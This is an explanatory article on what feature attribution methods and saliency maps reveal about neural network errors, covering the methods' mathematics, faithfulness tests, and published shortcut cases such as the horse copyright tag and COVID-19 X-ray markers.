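# What feature attribution and saliency maps can and cannot reveal about a neural network's reliability and errors

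## What attribution methods compute, and what would count as a sign of error

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Each method takes one input and the model's output for it, and scores every part of the input (each pixel of a photograph, each word of a sentence, each column of a table) by how much it contributed to that output. For images, the scores usually appear as a coloured overlay on the original, known as a saliency map or heatmap. Most of the standard methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, when neural networks were spreading into practical use and nobody could tell from a network's weights why it had given a particular answer.

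Some early papers on attribution methods presented them as useful for dealing with errors. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented its method as a way to decide whether to trust a single prediction, and to find out why a classifier should not be trusted. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) listed debugging among the uses of its method. Whether attribution scores can serve these purposes depends on how they are computed.

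Most of this literature is about classifiers. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels that people attached to example inputs, and the weights then stay fixed. Given a new photograph, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. An attribution can start from either the score or the probability, and the results can differ. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

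There is no single right way to divide one output among many features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Each method adds its own rule to pick one set.

### How six methods get their numbers

The oldest of the six is the gradient map. Simonyan and colleagues treated the network as if it were linear in the immediate neighbourhood of the picture, and took the slopes of that linear function as the scores:

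wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the class score and xᵢ is one input value. A colour pixel has three such values, and the map shows the largest of their three gradients, ignoring sign. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Because the map measures only the effect of small changes, it can miss what produced the score. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input that could have contributed to the rise.

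Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the way. It needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

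In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. (If the baseline is a collection of inputs, the average output over the collection replaces f(x′).) Completeness doesn't determine how this total is split among the features, and a proof about complete methods shows how little the split may reveal about a model's behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their formula satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. Others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then provided four sets of axioms that do single out the formula within a class of methods.

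SHAP borrows its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order, note how much the model's expected output changes as each arrives, and average over all orders. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set it out, with d features and v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known:

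φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. These scores are complete too, relative to the average prediction. With d features there are 2ᵈ sets, so the software samples them for anything larger than a small table. A less obvious difficulty is computing v(S), because a network needs a full input and the features outside S must be given values. Lundberg and Lee define these values by what the known features make likely, then approximate them by treating the features as independent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two ways of filling in values agree only when the features are independent, which they seldom are in real data.

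LIME makes no use of the network's insides. Ribeiro and colleagues cut a picture into patches of similar pixels and make a few thousand copies in which random patches are grey. They run the classifier on every copy, give more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fit a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy and π(z) its weight. A cap on the number of patches that may enter keeps g readable, and its coefficients are the attribution. The choice of pieces limits what can come out. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch is responsible, and no list of patches will explain it. Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular choice of weights, and no cap, the regression returns exact Shapley values. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and carry no such guarantee.

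Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and shares it out backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, let every neuron k pass its relevance Rₖ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each put in:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

In layer-wise relevance propagation, each neuron adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above and passes it down, so the total stays the same in every layer down to the pixels. The method's inventors acknowledged that this conservation rule alone doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful result. They constructed a scheme that satisfies the rule but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so it can never show that part of an image counted against the prediction.

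Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. A convolutional network builds up grids of activations, its feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map Aᵏ to get a weight αₖ, and form

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

For the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then enlarged to cover the whole photograph. This is why published Grad-CAM figures show soft blobs. The ReLU also sets negative values to zero, so the map does not show evidence against the class. The map's values do not add up to the class score.

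### One small function, several answers

These rules give different results even for a function of three features. Let f = 2·x1·x2 + x3, with the input (1,1,1) and the baseline (0,0,0). The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline. x1 and x2 contribute only when both are nonzero, while x3 contributes independently.

The gradient is (2·x2, 2·x1, 1), which is (2, 2, 1) at the input. Setting either x1 or x2 to 0 lowers the output by 2, from 3 to 1, and setting x3 to 0 lowers it by 1. For Integrated Gradients, the slope for x1 at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input is 2α, which averages 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. For Shapley values, x1 adds 0 in the half of the orders where it comes before x2 and 2 in the half where it comes after, so its average is also 1.

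| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Question behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | How fast does f change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Removing one feature | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | How far does f fall if only this feature goes to 0? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | What share of the climb from the baseline falls to this feature on a straight path? |
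| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | What does this feature add, averaged over all orders of arrival? |

In the top two rows x1 is twice as important as x3, while in the bottom two they are equal, and neither result is a mistake. The removal drops add up to 5 because the joint effect of x1 and x2 is counted once for each of them, whereas the complete methods split it between them. LIME can give either result, depending on how it weights the altered copies of the input. Fitted to all eight on-off versions with equal weights, it gives coefficients of (1,1,1) and a constant of −0.5, which add up to 2.5 instead of 3. As the weighting narrows to the copies closest to the input, the coefficients move towards (2,2,1).

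Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here only because of the function chosen. They disagree on an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, min(x1, x2) at the input (1,3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature half. Changing the baseline also changes the answer. With a baseline of (1,0,0), Integrated Gradients returns (0,2,1) for the original three-feature function at the same input. Sarpong and Commey, who work through a similar case with x1·x2, treat both answers as valid relative to their baselines and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". A heatmap therefore can't be fully interpreted without its baseline.

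Now suppose that f is the logit for "this machine part is defective". An output of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent. If the part is in fact sound, the prediction is wrong, but every number in the table stays the same because the calculations use the function, the input and a baseline, not the true label. Someone who knows the correct class can also compute a map for that class's score and compare the two, but that person already knows the prediction is wrong. Without the label, an attribution can indicate an error only indirectly. An observer who knows which evidence should matter may see that it did not, or wrong predictions may produce maps of a recognisable kind. Neither follows from the formulas, so both possibilities need testing.

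### Three questions about an error

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Knowing that something is wrong is also different from knowing why.

A single prediction can be checked against the true answer, such as a laboratory result or what an engineer finds on taking a part to pieces. In daily use that answer is missing or late, so people want a score that can be computed without it and that tends to be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. Testing such a score requires labelled examples that were not used in training, and a comparison with the model's own probability, which requires no extra computation.

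*Does the model rely on a shortcut?* A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that used the number would have been right most of the time. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut and still predict correctly, and a wrong prediction may involve no shortcut. An attribution seems useful here because it would list the number among the important features, where it is far easier to spot than in the raw data. Proving that the model relies on the number requires changing it, leaving the rest of the record alone, and seeing whether the output changes. Testing the model on patients whose numbers are not correlated with the diagnosis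 would show how much accuracy it loses by relying on them.

An attribution method can only distribute its score over the features of the input at hand, so it cannot assign any score to a cause of error that is not one of them. Such causes include mislabelled training examples, training data with no cases of this kind, a program that scaled the image wrongly, and a new hospital scanner whose images differ from those the model learned on (a distribution shift). The best evidence for a cause comes from correcting the suspected fault, retraining or rerunning the model, and checking that the error disappears when other changes of the same size leave it in place. The stakes of a misleading map are highest when someone is looking for the cause of an error. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a developer who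 explains an erroneous prediction in order to find and correct the feature behind it; if the explanation misrepresents the model, the developer corrects the wrong thing. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier noted that when a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

### Confidence, calibration and failure detection

The baseline for detecting wrong predictions is the model's confidence, usually the top probability in its output. Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, and five predictions are enough to show the difference.

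| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | correct |
| B | 0.90 | wrong |
| C | 0.80 | correct |
| D | 0.70 | correct |
| E | 0.60 | wrong |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The average confidence here is 0.79 and only three of the five answers are correct, a rate of 0.60, so the model is overconfident. (With more data one would compare the two separately at each level of confidence.)

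Failure detection ranks predictions, without using labels, to separate correct ones from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If predictions A, C and D are correct and B and E are wrong, there are six pairs to compare. A scores higher than both B and E, while C and D score higher than E but lower than B. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

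The two properties can vary independently. Subtracting 0.19 from every confidence makes the average match the accuracy but leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.67. Giving all five predictions a confidence of 0.60 instead makes the model calibrated on this set, but its confidence is then useless for finding its mistakes. Every pair is a tie, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.5. AUROC can also be used to test any number taken from an attribution, such as how concentrated the map is. A score above 0.5 would show that the number carries some information about errors. To be worth computing, the number should also beat plain confidence on the same predictions, or improve on it when the two are combined.

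### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Most people judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the right thing, which mixes plausibility with faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, from the same year, adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

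An explanation can easily be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Its output will sound reasonable but need not reflect what the classifier did. For the model that diagnoses from identification numbers, an attribution that puts all its weight on the number is faithful, though it would look absurd to any doctor. This attribution is useful because it exposes a fault that a method favouring sensible-looking regions would hide.

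The same confusion affects a common way of grading heatmaps, which measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction. In one of their pictures, of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients marks pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. The box method treats the leaf pixels as a fault in the map, even though the network may have used the leaf.

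Looking at a map cannot establish whether it is faithful, so researchers test it. Some replace the trained weights with random ones and check that the map changes. More often, they delete the features that the map ranks highest and measure how much the model's score falls. A large fall is taken as evidence for the ranking, but the score may fall only because an image with grey patches is unlike the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reports that the results of such tests also depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the score tracked is for the predicted class or the true one.

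Even without those complications, the measures can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues proved this for three common ones, and the function f = 2·x1·x2 + x3 illustrates it for two of them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which both score a selected set of features. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the set is deleted, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the set is kept, and a smaller fall is better. Suppose every input is 1, deleting an input sets it to 0, and one explanation ranks x1 as the most important feature while another ranks x3 first. Deleting x1 lowers the output from 3 to 1, and deleting x3 lowers it only to 2, so the first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only x1 lowers the output to 0, and keeping only x3 lowers it to 1, so the second explanation scores better on sufficiency.

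The third measure, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change, over a chosen set of alterations. When the alterations remove one feature at a time, the scores (2,2,1) are perfect and (1,1,1) have an average squared gap of 2/3. Removing all three features at once reverses the ranking, because the output falls by 3, as (1,1,1) predicts, while (2,2,1) predicts a fall of 5.

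A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Shanklin and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that "faithfulness" can be defined in more than one way, and that the intended use has to determine the definition. When someone suspects that the identification number causes errors, for example, the relevant comparison is between records that differ only in that number. A good average over random deletions is weak evidence about the number's effect.

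## Snow behind wolves and a copyright tag on horses: shortcuts found with heatmaps

Attribution methods got much of their reputation as diagnostic tools from a few cases in which a heatmap led researchers to a shortcut. The most famous is a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. It is also the least natural case, because Ribeiro and colleagues built the faulty model on purpose to see whether people would notice its flaw.

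"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a logistic regression classifier trained on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier took its inputs from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

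The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again.

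| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but the design leaves room for doubt. Twelve students had already thought of the snow from the predictions alone, helped by two mistakes that pointed straight at it. The same people answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. Nor did anyone see explanations of a sound classifier, so the experiment can't tell suspicion of a bad model from suspicion of models in general. (Other researchers later reran the task under controlled conditions.)

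The same paper reports a less famous shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were labelled "atheism".

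To estimate how the classifier would do elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. It got 57.3 per cent of them right, where guessing would get 50. A second version, trained after many of the suspect features were removed from the data, got 69.0 per cent. On the newsgroup test set, the original got 94.0 per cent and the second version 88.6, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the outside pages.

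### The horse classifier

PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, was for years a standard benchmark for image recognition. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compare two models on it, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The latter is an older type of model that summarises the local patterns in an image as a long list of statistics and passes them to a linear classifier.

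On horses the two models did almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector model. But in the heatmaps, the network's relevance fell on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's fell almost entirely on the bottom left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small copyright tag. Because the tag was in both the training and test images, the test score did not reveal that the model relied on it.

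In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), much the same team confirmed the suspicion by editing pictures. They removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, and the model predicted "horse". The second edit is stronger evidence, because making a picture look unnatural may lower a score but is unlikely to make a model classify a car as a horse. The neural network's output barely changed when they removed the tag.

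The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he had actually learned to read his questioners' faces, and failed when he couldn't see them. Researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model gets the right answer from an unintended cue.

Retellings of the case tend to leave out that the model that relied on the tag was not a neural network, and that four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag cannot account for most of the model's success. For many of the untagged pictures, the model relied on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. It also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones. On this benchmark, a person who treated relevance on the tag as a sign of a wrong prediction would therefore have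 picked out the horse pictures that the model was more likely to get right. The heatmap revealed a reliance on the tag that would cause errors later, on photographs from other sources.

### Sorting the maps before looking at them

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a reader can easily fail to notice that the same odd pattern keeps coming back. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis, which groups the maps by computer and leaves a person to interpret the groups:

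1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, 20 by 20 cells in the paper.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside and few links to the outside.
4. Inspect the groups, starting with the classes where they are most clearly separate.

The third step uses a matrix W with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. A diagonal matrix D holds the number of links each map has. The difference L = D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every group with no links to the rest. For example, if there are four maps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Real groups usually have some links between them. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095,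 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparison between classes of different sizes.

The method sorted the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse pictures into four groups: horse with rider, copyright tag in upright pictures, copyright tag in wide pictures, and hurdles with other riding scenery. Grouping the photographs themselves sorted them by colour and composition, and did not reveal the tag. This was a useful check on the method, but the team already knew what the method should find.

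The aeroplane shortcut was a new discovery, this time in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the team had made photographs square by repeating the pixels along their borders. For an aeroplane in flight, this adds smooth strips of blue. One small group of aeroplane heatmaps had its relevance on those strips. The researchers had missed this when they previously went through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

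They tested the idea by making the images square in other ways, such as cropping, mirroring, or filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Noise lowered the average aeroplane score most, while sky blue lowered it much less. On pictures without aeroplanes, smooth strips of a fitting colour raised the aeroplane score. The strips evidently influenced the network, but the team judged that it didn't rely mainly on them to recognise aeroplanes.

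### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, many groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. These groups had often taken all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) examined what such networks learn.

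The team had to rebuild the models first. Research groups had given out directions for making their models instead of the trained models themselves, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The results therefore concern a common recipe, and not any particular product. For training, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources. On X-rays from a hospital system in Valencia, Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance. (The measure was AUROC, here for telling infected from uninfected patients, so this does not mean that half as many diagnoses were correct.)

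Such a fall shows that something failed to carry over, but not what it was. The team ruled out some explanations unrelated to shortcuts. The gap remained with simpler models, and also when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of the disease in it.

For the saliency maps they used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, here the training images of uninfected patients. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Many also highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, or arrows drawn on the image. In one infected patient's X-ray the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs, and in another the only highlighted region was the diaphragm.

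A map like this shows which part of an image affects the prediction, but not which property of that part matters. A highlighted shoulder could mean that the network responds to bone, to brightness or to how the patient stood. So the team trained a generative adversarial network to redraw X-rays from the negative source as if they came from the positive one, and the other way round. The redrawn images differed from the originals in the lungs, in line with real signs of the disease, but also in the side markers and the brightness at the borders. A classifier might or might not use these differences between the two collections. When the team gave the redrawn images to the classifiers, the predictions reliably switched.

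Next they edited individual features by hand. They swapped the side markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's, and compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Change in odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected patient's marker placed on infected patient's X-ray | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
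| Infected patient's marker placed on uninfected patient's X-ray | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of an uninfected patient's X-ray | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

This is stronger evidence than the edited horse and car because the random patches show how much the output changes when any patch of that size is altered. But the figures in the table come from single examples and do not measure how many diagnoses depended on the markers.

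Testing at an outside hospital would not have exposed every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at both the original hospitals and new ones. If either is correlated with the disease in both places, a network can use it without its score dropping at the new hospital. Considering this together with the performance already lost, they concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

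Without such follow-up tests, similar heatmaps support much weaker conclusions. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* presents saliency maps for correctly detected cases from Leeds. The Grad-CAM maps mostly covered the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer gradient-based maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts. Researchers who already suspect a shortcut can also find it without a map. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that classifiers for collapsed lungs performed worse on images without chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition.

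### Models trained without labels

The models discussed so far learned one task from labelled examples. Many current systems instead start from a general model, trained without task-specific labels, that turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. Other people then train small classifiers on these representations, and a flaw in the general model can pass into every one of those classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such flaws in several models that anyone can download, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

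A general model has no class score to explain. The team explained similarity instead, measured by multiplying the representations of two images number by number and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, computes an ordinary LRP map for each number Φₖ in each representation, and combines the maps into a score for every pair of patches:

R(i, j) = Σₖ LRPᵢ(Φₖ(x)) · LRPⱼ(Φₖ(x′))

A high score means that patch i in the first image and patch j in the second together contribute strongly to the model's similarity score for the two images. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score came partly from a text logo in the lower left corner of both. Two other general models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck. For pictures of fish, all three models relied on the people in the pictures and hardly responded to the fish.

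Kauffmann and colleagues then measured how this affected accuracy. They trained classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish on top of each model. They retested the truck classifiers with a logo added to every picture, and the fish classifiers on only the pictures that included people. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a conventionally trained network for comparison.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish | Fish, only pictures with people |
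|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Conventional network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck results fit the maps well. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, while the two models whose maps did not highlight the logo lost almost no accuracy. When the team removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo recovered to 85.0 per cent. This confirmed that CLIP, a widely used model, uses the logo as a shortcut. Earlier work had already reported that conventionally trained networks rely on logos to recognise garbage trucks.

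The fish results are less clear-cut. CLIP's maps concentrated on human faces, but CLIP lost only 2.7 points, compared with 2.0 for the conventional network and 7.5 for Barlow Twins. Nobody could have predicted from the maps alone which model would lose the most.

The team also examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6 per cent accuracy (averaged over the two classes), but gave false alarms on 40 per cent of the uninfected patients from the more varied of its two image sources. Using BiLRP, the team traced the similarity between infected patients' X-rays to written annotations. These annotations could well explain the false alarms, but the two sources also differ in other ways, so the evidence is weaker than in the truck example.

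Their last example came from factory inspection. A simple detector compared photographs of products with photographs of flawless ones and reported anything too different as a defect. Its pixel heatmaps marked the actual defects, but also scattered background pixels for no obvious reason. The team then split the attribution by spatial frequency, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, and found that most of the background contribution came from very fine detail. They predicted that the detector would do worse if that detail disappeared. Switching to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out fine detail, raised the share of missed defects from 4 to 26 per cent. Blurring the images first, so that the detector couldn't use the fine detail, prevented most of this increase.

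### What the successful cases have in common

| Cue | Could a person recognise it in an ordinary map? | Evidence beyond the map |
|---|---|---|
| Snow behind wolves | Yes | The researchers chose the training photographs |
| Header words in newsgroup posts | Yes | Cleaned version did better on outside web pages |
| Copyright tag on horses | Yes | Removing the tag and adding it to a car |
| Blue strips around aeroplanes | Missed by eye, found by grouping maps | Other ways of filling the strips |
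| Side markers on X-rays | Yes | Exchanging markers, compared with random patches |
| Logo on garbage trucks | Yes | Adding a logo to every picture |
| Fine detail in product photographs | No, only after splitting by frequency | Smoother resizing, and blurring |

Most of these cues are the easiest kind of shortcut to find with a heatmap, because they are small, appear in a definite place, and are obviously irrelevant once highlighted. A patient's sex isn't confined to one place on an X-ray, so the heatmap for a network that used it would presumably highlight ordinary anatomy, which a doctor might find reassuring.

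Comparing many maps was decisive in the aeroplane case and showed the scale of the horse case, but a single explanation was enough to expose the newsgroup headers. In every row, the map gave reason to suspect a shortcut, and evidence from outside the map confirmed it. The maps also deserve less credit because the chest drain study reached the same kind of conclusion from a suspicion that came from elsewhere.

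These cases don't show how often a person inspecting heatmaps would miss a shortcut, because shortcuts that nobody notices don't get published. Ten published finds could come from twelve faulty models or from a thousand. The studies do suggest that misses are not rare. Experts in the method who were looking for problems missed the blue strips. One heatmap method can also miss what another shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks on the video game Breakout, in which a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. LRP maps gave the tunnel more and more relevance as the networks learned the strategy, while gradient maps gave it none in any of the six networks.

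To estimate how often heatmap inspection misses shortcuts, researchers need models with known faults and inspectors who have not been told what to look for. They also need some models without faults, because a method that makes every model look suspicious would find every shortcut but could not distinguish faulty models from sound ones.

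## Faults planted on purpose in image classifiers

When researchers plant a fault in a network, they know what a heatmap should reveal. The most drastic fault is replacing the trained weights with random numbers, which erases everything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used this fault to test attribution methods. If a method produces the same map before and after the weights are replaced, the map cannot depend on what the network learned.

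### Maps drawn from ruined networks

The team randomised the weights of the layer nearest the output, recomputed the maps, and continued towards the input until no trained layer remained. For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 steps. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged, and ran the procedure on small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

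The team compared the maps using several measures. Spearman rank correlation is high when pixels have the same order of importance in two maps, and the team computed it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Another measure compared the directions of edges.

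The gradient map changed as random values replaced the weights, and the team counted Grad-CAM as sensitive too. But by SSIM alone, Grad-CAM on Inception v3 scored about as high as the methods that failed, so the result depends on the measure. Guided Backpropagation showed no change on any of the networks, however many layers were random. It computes a gradient map but sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way.

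Integrated Gradients fell in between. In its map of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, were no longer related to those in the original map, but a person looking at the outline would not notice.

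The outline survives because the formula multiplies by x − x′, the input minus the baseline, which does not depend on the weights. With a black baseline, every black pixel around a handwritten digit scores zero whatever the network has learned, so the digit always stands out. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues left out the multiplier in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was roughly half as high. In a language model that classified film reviews, the maps changed with or without the multiplier. That model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the scores over the list, so positive and negative values tend to cancel.

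In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit pictures and trained a network until it matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only have memorised the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. Its gradient maps differed greatly from those of a network trained on the correct labels. But its Guided Backpropagation maps still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and its Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit's shape.

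A map that would look the same for an untrained network is no evidence of what the network learned in training. In the team's example, if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses. The test is easy to run, and researchers have since applied it to chest X-ray classifiers, among others.

The maps that fail also look the most convincing. The team compared them with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and found them strikingly similar. In a photograph of one animal, most of the strong edges belong to the animal, so a drawing of the edges resembles the map that a sensible classifier should produce.

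Even a single layer with one random filter can produce such edges. The gradient at a pixel is a sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring ReLUs that are active. This sum is constant in a uniform area, because the same ReLUs are active everywhere, but it changes at an edge, because the set of active ReLUs changes there.

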